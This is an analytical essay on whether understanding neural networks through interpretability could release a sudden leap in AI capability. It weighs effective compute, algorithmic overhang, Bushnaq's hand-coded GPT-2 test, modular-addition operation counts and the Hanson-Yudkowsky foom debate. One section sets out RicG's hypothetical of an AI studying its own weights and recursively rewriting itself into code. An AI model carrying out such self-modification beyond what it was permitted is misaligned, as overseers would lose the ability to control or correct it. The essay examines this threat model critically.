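# Would Understanding AI Well Enough to Design It Cause a Sudden Jump in Capability?

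## How AI is built today, and how a jump in capability would be measured

Products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large neural networks, which are programs that use billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Companies set the weights through a training process rather than by hand, running it for months on many thousands of chips. The resulting system works, but the company's own staff cannot explain in any detail how it produces its outputs. Interpretability is the field of research that tries to explain this by studying the network's internal parts.

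Much of the interest in understanding how AI works comes from safety concerns. But understanding a machine usually helps people build a better one, and some researchers worry about where this could lead. If they understood trained networks well enough to design AI systems deliberately, the designs might need far less computing power than training does now, and capability might leap. Other researchers expect understanding to arrive piece by piece, with each piece bringing a modest engineering gain that soon becomes part of ordinary progress. The two groups can't settle much of this disagreement until they agree on what counts as a leap. Even a tenfold gain in efficiency, for example, equals only roughly half a year to a year of normal progress at AI's recent pace.

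### What people write and what training produces

The people who build a language model choose an architecture (the fixed arrangement of arithmetic through which the input passes, today usually a variant of a design named the Transformer), a body of data, an objective that scores the model's output, and an optimizer, which is the rule for changing the weights. Training then starts from random weights. The network reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The score, or loss, is

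L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability the network gave to the token that really came next, and N is the number of tokens. A confident right guess adds almost nothing to L and a confident wrong one adds a great deal. Calculus gives, for each weight, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss. The optimizer moves every weight a little in that direction, and the cycle repeats over trillions of tokens.

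This stage is called pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes pretraining loss as a measure of how well the raw model compresses text. It distinguishes pretraining from a second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. Neither stage requires anyone to know how the network gets its answers. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), developers need only design the training process, and in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. OpenAI's chief scientist writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that the techniques used in modern AI mostly harness a predictor trained on a very large corpus, although from afar modern AI may look like older software, with a set of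 techniques for particular abilities.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2025), borrows the interpretability researcher Chris Olah's phrase that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers set the conditions for training but can't predict the exact structure that results, much as a gardener chooses the species and puts up a trellis but can't predict the plant's exact shape.

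Interpretability researchers try to recover the procedure that a network has developed in training. Sharkey and colleagues describe the usual method as breaking the network into simpler parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing it. When this works, it gives a causal explanation of how the network produces its output. Amodei gives the example of a model that has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature (a pattern of activity that stands for a concept) for Dallas triggers one for Texas, and Texas together with "capital" triggers Austin. Researchers in the ambitious branch of the field, "mechanistic" interpretability, want to recover the whole algorithm and not just a list of the concepts involved. They were still far from that goal when Amodei wrote. Anthropic's team had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, and believed that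 even a small model might hold a billion or more.

### Deliberate design

Hubinger (2019), *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, is a standard early statement of the idea that such knowledge could change how people build AI. Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time, and Hubinger warns that the text is his own interpretation of what Olah believed. In this account, machine learning researchers work by trial and error. They try many techniques on the standard tests and keep whatever scores best. With much better tools for looking inside models, they could work by deliberate design, using an understanding of why a model works to improve it.

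Olah compares AI development to building bridges. Someone who has only seen bridges built by piling up wood without any principles may see no special danger in a bigger one. Once they have watched an engineer analyse a structure properly, a bridge built without that analysis looks alarming. The analogy is about professional standards, and it supports the claim that partial understanding would make the remaining ignorance harder to ignore, but it doesn't address how much wood a good engineer saves. For understanding to cause a jump in capability, the engineer must also be able to build the same bridge with a tenth of the wood, or a thousandth. Hubinger grants that the shift would probably speed up capabilities, provided that design from understanding can beat automated search, but neither he nor Olah estimates the saving.

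### Two algorithms with similar names

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from conflating the learning algorithm with the learned algorithm, either of which a researcher might understand. The learning algorithm is the architecture, objective and optimizer that people write, which together produce weights from data. The learned algorithm is the procedure that training leaves in those weights.

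Addition on a clock face shows the difference between a learning algorithm and the algorithm it produces. On a twelve-hour clock, nine plus five is two, because the sum starts again from zero at twelve. Sharkey and colleagues describe a case in which researchers trained a small transformer on sums of this kind, using an ordinary learning algorithm much like the one for a language model. Researchers discovered only afterwards, to their surprise, that the network had learned a Fourier method. The method in effect turns each number into an angle and adds the angles using sines and cosines. Angles repeat after a full circle, so the sum wraps around as it does on a clock.

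A programmer who knows what the network computes can replace it with one line of code and skip the training. This eliminates almost all the computation, but only for clock arithmetic. The discovery does not by itself tell anyone how to train a better translator. An improvement to the learning algorithm, by contrast, reduces the computation needed for every later model and may require no knowledge of how any model works inside. For example, the Chinchilla scaling rules, which corrected the earlier Kaplan rules and changed how developers divide computing power between a larger network and more data, came from fitting curves to the outward performance of many training runs.

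Understanding could therefore lead to a sudden gain in two ways. The learned algorithms of large models might be compact enough for people to write out, as in the clock example, or knowing learned algorithms might show people how to change the learning algorithm. Evidence for one may be irrelevant to the other.

### Effective compute and overhang

Comparing a new idea with a new data centre takes a common currency, and the usual one is effective compute:

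E = A × C

Here C is physical compute, the number of arithmetic operations in training, and A is algorithmic efficiency relative to some reference method. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the operations, A has tripled, and a developer with an unchanged budget can do as much as one with three times the chips and the old method. Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), defines algorithmic efficiency this way and notes that "algorithmic" is something of a misnomer, because A also rises when the data get better. Better data may account for most of the rise in A. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested combinations of public model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 at small scale and found a 12-fold gain from data and a 3.7-fold gain from the models.

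The compute-equivalent gain of a better method is the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach the same performance. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) define it as a function f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. They use a function because the gain can vary with the amount of compute. When they compared small Transformers with LSTMs, the architecture that Transformers displaced, they found a gain of 7.9× at a lower level of performance and 29×, nearly four times as much, at a higher one.

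The measured gain therefore depends on who measures it and how. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented figures. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the newer model, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3×. But suppose it trains a smaller model with the 2026 method, using only 10²⁵ operations, and the 2025 method would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match it. The gain is then 2.5×, and the rest of the reported figure came from having more chips. The lower figure is the right one for an insight that arrives while the amount of hardware is fixed, as in most scenarios for a sudden jump.

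An overhang is capability that is available in principle but unused. In a hardware overhang, the unused resource is C. The chips and the methods to exploit them exist, but nobody has yet combined them in one large run. Money and a few months of engineering are enough to release it. An algorithmic overhang is a gap in A. Existing hardware and data could already support a much more capable system if anyone knew better algorithms, so only a discovery can release it. Researchers can roughly measure a hardware overhang by adding up chips, but they can't measure an algorithmic overhang in advance because they would need to know the best possible algorithm. The worry about interpretability is that the algorithmic overhang is large and that understanding AI would release it.

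### Three meanings of "sudden"

People who expect a sudden jump may mean a large gain in capability, a fast one, or one that a single group holds, and any of these can happen without the others.

Size is a matter of comparison with the past. A discontinuity, in the sense used here, is a single step worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. It need not be quick in calendar time. A thousandfold better learning algorithm does nothing until someone trains a model with it, and a frontier training run takes months. (A system that people wrote out directly would skip the wait.)

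Speed is how much progress happens in a given time. If fifty successive improvements of 10 per cent each arrive within a month, they multiply to about 117×, so progress is very fast even though no single step is large. This calculation assumes that the gains multiply fully, which real ones often don't. Gundlach and colleagues tested a set of changes whose separate gains multiply to 21.7× and got 7.9× from the combination. Disputes about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, are largely about speed and how evenly the change happens.

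The pace of progress is also hard to measure as it happens. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale by assuming that a model's score on a test depends on the difference between the model's capability and the test's difficulty. In simulated data, this method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also detected an acceleration in 38 per cent of the simulations that had none. In real data, it detected an acceleration in April 2024, after which the capability of the leading models grew 1.95 times as fast as before.

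It also matters who has the gain. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the ten best models, from several companies, lay within about 0.2 units of each other, or about four months of progress at the frontier's rate of 0.55 units a year. A company that found a tenfold gain and kept it secret would gain perhaps eight months on its rivals, which is a serious commercial lead but far from the monopoly that some scenarios assume. If the idea leaked, or if rivals could learn it by studying the company's products, the jump would be just as large for the world but would give no one group power over the rest.

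### From a gain to years of progress

If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, it grows by gᵗ in t years. A one-off gain of factor k is therefore worth

t = log k / log g

years of ordinary progress. Gundlach and colleagues give the historical inputs. Compute for notable models grew 4.1× a year, and an earlier estimate, from statistical analysis of published models and with wide error bars, has algorithms becoming 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Over eleven years that is about 2.5× a year, so g is 4.1 × 2.5, or roughly 10. A tenfold gain is then worth one year and a thousandfold gain three. To be worth ten years, a step would have to reach about 10¹⁰. Measured against the algorithmic trend alone, the ten-year mark is only about 9,000×.

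More recent estimates put both factors higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated in November, puts growth in training compute for frontier language models at 5× a year since 2020. There is no agreed figure for algorithmic progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2× to 6× a year, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still relies in part on compute needs halving every 8.4 months, or about 2.7× a year. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is 6×, with values from 1× to 50× depending on the family of models used for calibration. Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess of 10× when post-training is included, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 50×. The table repeats the calculation for the historical figures and four of these rates.

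| Algorithmic growth per year | Compute growth per year | g | 10× gain is worth | 1,000× gain is worth | Ten years' worth, combined trend | Ten years' worth, algorithms alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× (2012–2023) | 4.1× | 10 | 12 months | 3.0 years | 10¹⁰ | 9,000 |
| 2× | 5× | 10 | 12 months | 3.0 years | 10¹⁰ | 1,000 |
| 6× | 5× | 30 | 8 months | 2.0 years | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 6 × 10⁷ |
| 10× | 5× | 50 | 7 months | 1.8 years | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁰ |
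| 50× | 5× | 250 | 5 months | 1.3 years | 10²⁴ | 10¹⁷ |

Test scores give a similar answer. In Ho and colleagues' fit, ten times the training compute adds about 0.39 units of capability, and at 0.55 units a year that gain takes a little over eight months. This result agrees with the 6× row partly because both figures come from the same data.

The faster the field moves, the less any one discovery stands out, and at the upper rates the ten-year standard becomes close to meaningless. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, one of the largest runs with a public estimate, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A gain of 10¹⁷ would mean matching that model with 5 × 10⁹ operations, fewer than one for every hundred tokens in a corpus of trillions. No method that reads the corpus even once could do this, and only a system that people wrote out in full could meet the standard.

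Whether a gain counts as a discontinuity therefore depends on the trend it is compared with. At historical rates, a thousandfold gain equals three years of combined progress or nearly eight years of algorithmic progress, so two people could disagree about whether it is a discontinuity without either being wrong. Capability depends on E, whatever its source, so the combined trend is the right one for measuring how far ahead of schedule the world would be. The algorithmic trend is better for judging whether deliberate design had achieved something that trial and error would not have reached for a long time.

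Even a carefully chosen trend may change. Training runs cannot keep getting longer, and Epoch AI expects them to reach their limit around 2027, which could slow the growth of C. Progress in pretraining, however, seems to have sped up. OpenAI has published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code, and Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact of measurement. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reports this in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), doubts it but concedes that the set of test data is small. A pseudonymous forum user, gw (2026), suggests a more mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*, which is that OpenAI fixed its problems with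 pretraining, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then drew on a hardware overhang. Whatever the cause, the measured size of a jump depends on which years set the trend, because a year at the new pace counts as seven years of progress on the 2022–2025 line but only one year on a line that starts in February 2026.

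## The argument that understanding would release a sudden gain

Nobody can measure an algorithmic overhang in advance, so the case for a large one rests on argument. Its advocates made that case mostly in forum posts in 2023, and each post gives only part of it. Put in order, the argument has five premises:

1. Current AI algorithms are far from the best that existing hardware and data would allow.
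2. The gap persists because people found those algorithms by trial and error.
3. Interpretability would show what trained networks do.
4. People or AIs could turn that knowledge into much better systems.
5. They could do so quickly.

A sudden gain requires all five premises to be true. If only the fifth is false, the gain is just as large but arrives over many years and looks like ordinary progress. Premises 1 and 2 are about the learning algorithm, but premise 3 is about knowledge of the algorithms that networks learn. Premise 4 has to connect the two, which requires researchers either to replace networks with written-out algorithms or to use what they find in networks to improve training.

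### Room for improvement

Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, asked several researchers whether publishing such work was wise. One of them, Lucius Bushnaq, states the first two premises. He thinks people arrived at today's architectures mainly by "not-very-educated guesswork", and he sees little evidence that they are close to the best that existing chips and data could support.

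History supports his first premise. If algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, the methods of 2012 were at least that far from the best possible, and there is no obvious reason why progress should have ended in 2023. People also point to the human brain, which learns to talk from far less text than a language model is trained on. But none of this measures how far today's methods are from the best possible. If better data account for most of the recent gain, as Patel and Han's small-scale tests suggest, some of the remaining gap probably comes from data too, and looking inside a network may not reveal it.

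On the second premise, Hobbhahn and Chan observe that most advances came from high-level insights combined with trial and error rather than from a detailed understanding of networks. This kind of search keeps whatever scores best now, so it can miss a design that improves results only after several changes are made together. That would explain why a gap persists, but so would the cost of experiments. Gundlach and colleagues found that the advantage of Transformers over LSTMs was nearly four times as large at the higher level of performance. If the best ideas show their advantage only in large training runs, researchers lack the chips to test them, as would someone who understood a small network perfectly.

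### How much of a network people can read

The best evidence for premise 3 comes from small networks trained on narrow tasks. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained small Transformers on problems such as finding the most frequent character in a string. They translated the weights into a version of RASP, a programming language whose basic operations mirror a Transformer's, and then deleted the parts that made little difference to the output. For one network, this shortened the program from 16,201,616 lines to three, which count the characters and pick the most common one. The team accepted a program if it matched the network's answers on at least 90 per cent of inputs.

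Among networks that had learned to handle inputs longer than any in their training, the method worked for eight algorithmic problems and for nine of fourteen artificial languages. It failed on networks that could not handle longer inputs, probably because they relied on a messy set of rules of thumb and there was no short program to find. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, because its training data are so varied, but it might contain short programs for particular tasks.

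Results from language models are more mixed. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had an AI write Python functions to stand in for attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that determine which other tokens each token draws on. The AI wrote one program for each of 1,664 heads in four models, at a cost of about $150. Replacing a quarter of the heads in three of the models raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss L) by as little as 16 per cent on average. On question-answering tests, however, deleting the heads that were easiest to replace did about as little harm in two of the models as replacing them, so those heads probably contributed little. The programs also supply only the pattern of attention. Trained weights still determine what information passes between tokens, and the rest of the network is unchanged.

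In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied a type of Transformer in which most weights are zero, which makes the others easier to study. They found a single short description for 12 to 31 per cent of the weights. That is an advance on being able to explain almost none, but most of the weights still have no such description.

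### Bushnaq's test

Bushnaq sets a demanding standard for the understanding that premise 4 requires. He thinks that to align AI properly and detect deception, people would probably need to understand language models well enough to write one by hand in the programming language C that performs roughly as well as GPT-2 (released by OpenAI in 2019), without any numerical optimisation. He expects that level of insight to carry a high risk of massive capability improvements.

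Nicholas Carlini has written a C program that runs GPT-2, but it depends on the weights that OpenAI's training produced. Bushnaq's programmer, by contrast, would have no trained weights and would have to supply all the information about grammar, facts and style that a model gets from training. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes language models as running algorithms that people tried for decades to write by hand and could not.

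A hand-written GPT-2 would be of little use in itself, since GPT-2 is very weak by today's standards. The risk would come from what its programmers had learned. They would know why each part was there, could presumably keep improving it, and would not have to pay for a training run after every change. A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post makes a similar argument about AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. The commenter would expect large side effects on capabilities if a tool let people read how AlphaGo chooses its moves and rewrite the method in C without the network. In this view, the knowledge needed to control a system comes from the same science as the knowledge needed to improve it, just as the same quantum mechanics applies to both reactors and bombs.

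Another commenter doubts that improvements would come so easily, because many people are already struggling to get more out of the standard training method, and research with a different aim is unlikely to succeed by accident. Bushnaq's inference also has a gap, since he doesn't require the program to be short. Someone might understand GPT-2 and find that it consists of a hundred million small rules, none of which matters much. The C version would then be enormous and tedious to improve, and would need at least as much compute to run as the network.

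Researchers are still far from passing the test. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) describes a method that splits a language model's weights into simpler pieces, and applies it to a small model. In July 2026, Bushnaq's page on the forum LessWrong listed a challenge to write by hand the weights of a network that memorises sequences efficiently, which is a much simpler task than talking.

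### Superposition and rare large effects

An insight might also improve the learning algorithm without anybody writing out a whole model. Hobbhahn and Chan argue that the effects of research findings are heavy-tailed, meaning that most have little effect and a few account for most of the total. Their example of a finding with huge consequences is the original Transformer paper. This is a good reason not to assume that a major interpretability paper would be harmless because five minor ones were. But the argument applies to any basic research on neural networks, and it gives no reason to think that interpretability in particular will produce the next big result.

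Their candidate for such a result is a breakthrough in understanding superposition. Networks seem to use superposition to represent many more concepts in a layer than the layer has numbers. This is possible because a concept can correspond to a direction, meaning a pattern across all the numbers, instead of a single number. A layer with 1,000 numbers has room for only 1,000 directions at exact right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. The concepts then interfere with one another slightly, which does little harm as long as only a few are active at once. Superposition is a large part of why networks are hard to interpret, since each number is involved in many concepts.

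Hobbhahn and Chan suggest that a breakthrough here could make language models much easier to understand and lead to more efficient architectures, which might, for example, cut the compute that Transformers need by a factor of ten. They don't derive the figure or explain where the reduction would come from. One possibility is that a network computes with all its concepts on every passage, although only a few are relevant, and a designer who knew which ones mattered could skip the rest. In a footnote, they add that a technique for listing the concepts in a trained network would be less likely to advance capabilities than a fundamental insight into Transformers.

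Packing many concepts into few numbers may instead already be an efficient use of hardware, in which case a network that gave each concept its own space would be larger and slower. Stephen Casper, another of the researchers they asked, notes that in most existing examples the more interpretable model is the less capable one. Even if the tenfold saving is real, it would equal about two and a half years of algorithmic progress at the historical rate, or one year if growth in computing power is also counted. To produce a discontinuity, understanding superposition would have to yield a far larger gain than that.

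### An AI that rewrites itself

The fifth premise, speed, gets its fullest treatment in *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* (2023), a post by a pseudonymous forum user, RicG. OpenAI had just used GPT-4 to write explanations of the neurons in GPT-2, and RicG asked what would happen if a much more capable AI did such work on itself. The scenario goes as follows:

1. A company trains a neural network that is better than people in most domains, and aligns it with the methods of the day.
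2. The AI becomes good at interpretability, and the company lets it study its own weights.
3. It works out the algorithms that its network uses and replaces parts of the network with ordinary code.
4. It improves the code. The better version then improves the code again, and so on, with no training run in between.

Step 4 would make the gain sudden because it skips the months of training that a better learning algorithm requires. RicG writes that the AI would need only its weights and "pen and paper", and that it could ignore any diminishing returns from more compute or data. The scenario is less abrupt than the title suggests, though, because RicG allows the AI a couple of years of research to work out its own inner workings before the explosion.

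The post lists eight assumptions. Five of them concern the jump itself:

- People or AIs can turn neural networks into algorithms.
- Algorithms are easier to reason about than weights.
- Self-improvement of the algorithms can feed on itself, so that each gain leads to more than one further gain.
- Intelligence can go much higher than deep learning alone can take it.
- The algorithms would run efficiently enough on hardware that exists or soon will.

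The other three concern the danger: capabilities would extend to new situations better than alignment would, understanding one AI might not teach people how to align it or AI in general, and powerful AI would be widespread before anyone had solved either interpretability or alignment. RicG concludes that companies should forbid AI systems from studying their own weights.

RicG calls the assumption about hardware "maybe my shakiest", because graphics chips already perform matrix multiplication so well. This doubt is serious because such chips work fastest on large, uniform blocks of multiplication and much more slowly on code full of branches and exceptions, so a program with a hundredth of the operations may not finish any sooner. For example, Hayes and colleagues' Python functions, some of which use software for parsing grammar, explain a network but are not an obvious way to speed it up.

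A commenter raised a different problem, which is that a network would need a larger network to understand it, and that one a larger one still. RicG replied that networks seem to be modular enough for an AI to interpret itself piece by piece, and the post doesn't require the AI to convert everything. Partial conversion limits the saving, however. If code takes over a share f of the computation and costs nothing to run, the whole system becomes

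1 / (1 − f)

times as fast. Replacing half the network doubles the speed, and a tenfold gain requires replacing 90 per cent of it. To get much more from a small share, the new code would have to make the system more intelligent as well as cheaper. RicG expects that it would, but offers no example.

### Counting the operations in modular addition

RicG gives one example, the clock arithmetic described earlier, in reply to a commenter who doubted that networks could become algorithms at all. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer Transformer to add two numbers on a clock with 113 hours. The input is a, b and an equals sign, and the output is a score for each of the 113 possible answers.

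The network first converts a and b into angles. For a frequency k, the angle for a is wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network holds it as a sine and a cosine. It then combines the two numbers using the identities that students learn in trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it gives every candidate answer c a score based on

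cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. Take 100 + 50, which is 37 on this clock. At frequency 14 the right answer scores 1, but 45 scores 0.998, which is too close for comfort. At frequency 35, 45 scores −0.99. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up the results. With equal weights, 37 gets a total of 5 and 45 gets about 1.4.

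The team tested this account by replacing the network's scores with the formula. The loss on unseen sums fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the formula did slightly better than the network it described. The improvement hardly matters in practice, because the network was already almost always right.

The dimensions in the paper are enough to estimate the cost of one answer. The network represents each token with 128 numbers and has four attention heads of 32 numbers each and a hidden layer of 512. Counting each multiplication together with the addition that follows it, and only the work that the answer depends on, gives:

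| Step | Multiply-adds |
|---|---|
| Attention queries, for the equals sign | 128 × 128 = 16,384 |
| Attention keys and values, for three tokens | 2 × 3 × 128 × 128 = 98,304 |
| Comparing and mixing the tokens | 2 × 4 × 3 × 32 = 768 |
| Attention output | 128 × 128 = 16,384 |
| Hidden layer, in and out | 2 × 128 × 512 = 131,072 |
| Scores for 113 answers | 113 × 128 = 14,464 |
| Total | 277,376 |

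An ordinary processor needs about three instructions: add the numbers, compare the result with 113, and subtract 113 if necessary. The network therefore does roughly 90,000 times as much work. Unlike the three instructions, it also had to be trained. Training took 40,000 rounds on about 3,800 sums, and a round takes about three times as much computation as simply working out the answers, so the total was more than 10¹⁴ multiply-adds.

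Only part of this saving comes from understanding the network, so it supports the overhang argument less than it first appears to. A programmer who copied the network's trigonometric method exactly, looking up the sines and cosines in a table, would need about 1,150 multiplications: 20 to combine the angles and 1,130 to score 113 answers at five frequencies. That is about 240 times fewer than the network uses. The remaining factor of nearly 400 comes from replacing the trigonometry with ordinary addition, which is not in the weights. Nanda and colleagues knew about ordinary addition from the start because they had set the task.

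RicG imagines someone who studies the network's strange method without knowing its purpose, realises that it is addition, and writes the three instructions. That could happen, but only if the person recognises the result. Multiplication on the same kind of clock shows how hard this can be. Researchers analysed it with the mathematical transform that had worked for addition, saw a dense mixture of frequencies, and took the method to be less interpretable. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a transform suited to multiplication makes the pattern simple, and that the network uses discrete logarithms to turn multiplication into addition. Although the mathematics was old and the task simple to describe, it took about three years after the addition result for someone to apply it. An AI might be much quicker, but premise 5 assumes this without evidence from a case where nobody knew the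 answer beforehand.

### Closed tasks and open ones

Seth Herd, the commenter who had doubted the conversion, had spent a couple of decades working with neural networks and thinking about how they perform human cognition. He accepted the example but denied that it was typical. Arithmetic is a closed task, meaning that people know exactly how it works and have nothing more to learn about it, and brains and networks are wildly inefficient at it. Herd thinks networks are already quite efficient at perception, language and planning, because those tasks depend on a huge number of learned associations.

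Herd's best illustration is planning. People probably solve new problems with some kind of tree search, looking ahead along different lines of action, and the search procedure is simple to code. But the search works well only with good estimates of which lines are worth following. In his account, those estimates come from large networks with good learning rules, and nobody can compress these networks very far. They need a lot of computation because the problem is hard. He adds that converting a network into fixed code may speed it up but destroys its ability to keep learning, which matters at least as much as speed. He concludes that self-rewriting is one more route to self-improvement and a minor concern compared with others.

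RicG answered that the post was about learned algorithms, and that better learning algorithms might well exist too. In RicG's view, poetry and theorem-proving only look like open tasks because people don't know how GPT-4 does them. If someone extracted the method, both would become closed tasks like arithmetic. RicG's main reply was that training proceeds by small steps, so it may be unable to reach algorithms that an intelligent designer could write down. Evolution, similarly, could never give animals steel bones, however useful, because no series of small, useful changes leads from bone to steel.

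Dimitris Papailiopoulos's contest to build the smallest Transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers offers some small-scale evidence for this. By spring 2026, the smallest model with hand-written weights had 10 parameters and the smallest trained one had 62, and both got every test sum right. He notes that a hand-written model can be smaller because training doesn't have to be able to find it. Here, design produced a model about six times smaller than search did. But the trained record had already come down from 6,080 parameters as contestants found better architectures and training methods, and Nanda and colleagues' network for a comparable task has well over 200,000 weights. Most of the waste in that network was therefore spare capacity, which people can remove without giving up training.

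The steel-bones reply also creates a problem for the argument it defends. If training can't reach the best algorithms, interpretability won't find them in the weights, just as engineers didn't learn to make steel by studying bones. In the addition example, the network contained the trigonometric method, and people supplied the better one. The reply strengthens premise 1, that better algorithms exist, but weakens the link between premises 3 and 4, because reading a network may be a poor way to discover algorithms it couldn't learn.

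Neither side has much evidence about the tasks that matter most. Herd admits that he hasn't justified his view that algorithms would do no better than networks on hard problems, and RicG concedes that nothing hand-coded comes close to GPT-2. Modular addition shows that a network can use tens of thousands of times more computation than necessary when a short exact method exists. Developers already take advantage of this when they let a language model use a calculator or run code. To get the same reduction on the model's other tasks, such as conversation and planning, they would need short exact methods for those too, and no one has found any.

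## Whether intelligence has a compact core or is mostly learned detail

How much a better understanding of AI could increase its capability depends on how long the explanation would be. If general intelligence has a compact core, meaning a method short enough to fit in a paper or a few thousand lines of code, anyone who discovered it or read about it could use it within weeks. But intelligence may instead consist mostly of facts, habits and rules of thumb that each help in a few situations. Understanding one of them would then add little capability, because there would be millions more to learn.

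Today's language models combine a short learning algorithm with an enormous learned one. A few hundred lines of code can define and train a small Transformer, but the weights of a large one fill hundreds of gigabytes. Hardly anyone expects to compress those weights to a page, partly because they store facts like the capital of Texas, which can't be derived from any principle. People who believe in a compact core mostly mean a different learning algorithm, perhaps no longer than today's, that would learn the detail much faster and from much less data.

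### Architecture against content

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this on a shared blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Yudkowsky expected AI to "foom", which means a local leap far beyond everything else within weeks or hours, according to the definition quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*.

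Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which secretly uses its tools to improve those same tools until it can take over most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had the key ideas long before almost anyone else, and his team used its own inventions in its work, but it still lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that traveling forward in time to see a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much, because a useful tool also needs "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

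Yudkowsky pointed out that the human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and that building one doesn't seem to take a thousand times as many genes as building a chimpanzee's. Yet people can make things far beyond any chimpanzee's ability, so a modest change in design seems to have had an enormous effect. He called this only a light suggestion, since a few million years leave time for many changes. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) he attributed the gap to "a whole bag of design improvements", so even his favourite example may involve a fairly long list of improvements rather than a single one.

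Hanson thought the main human advantage was culture. Once language let people pass on what they had learned, knowledge could build up over generations without a great change in the brain's architecture. He kept to this view in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, where he traces culture and language to several modest improvements in the brain. But a chimpanzee raised among people absorbs very little of their culture, so exposure to culture is not enough. A small change in design could matter a great deal if it provides the ability to absorb knowledge, even if most of what an adult can do is learned afterwards.

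After debating Yudkowsky in person in 2011, Hanson reduced the dispute to how "chunky" the undiscovered insights into thinking are (*Debating Yudkowsky*, 2011). He expected big ones to be rare. Studies of innovation find that most of the value comes from many small improvements, and AI had mostly advanced when cheaper hardware let people apply old methods more vigorously. He also cited Doug Lenat, whose program Eurisko could modify its own rules of thumb. Lenat concluded from Eurisko that machines lacked knowledge rather than architecture, and went on to build Cyc, a vast database of common sense. Hanson admitted that Cyc still didn't learn fast.

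Language models have since partly confirmed both men's predictions. They need trillions of tokens of human writing and a great deal of hardware, as Hanson would expect, and better data may account for most of their recent gains in efficiency. But a single general algorithm learned law, chemistry and cooking from text without being tailored to any of them, which is much closer to Yudkowsky's picture than to Cyc, where people entered the knowledge by hand.

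### AlphaGo Zero

The argument resumed in October 2017, when the AI company DeepMind announced the Go program AlphaGo Zero. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had learned partly from the games of human experts, and used one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both tasks and learned only by playing against itself. It surpassed the best human players after three days.

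Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted the program as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. People had spent centuries working out how to play Go, and DeepMind discarded all of that knowledge and ended up with a better player. In Hanson's view, a large body of specialised knowledge from many companies should have prevented one laboratory from pulling so far ahead. Go programs had also gone from nowhere near professional level to strongly superhuman in about two years, without any AI improving itself.

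Hanson replied that computer science had long produced simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. Most economic work needs complicated combinations of such tools, and managing the complexity is usually the hard part. He thought the best evidence would come from the complexity of systems that were both strong and broad, and a Go program wasn't broad. Language models are broad, and their architecture is still fairly simple, so by Hanson's test the evidence has moved towards Yudkowsky's view since 2017.

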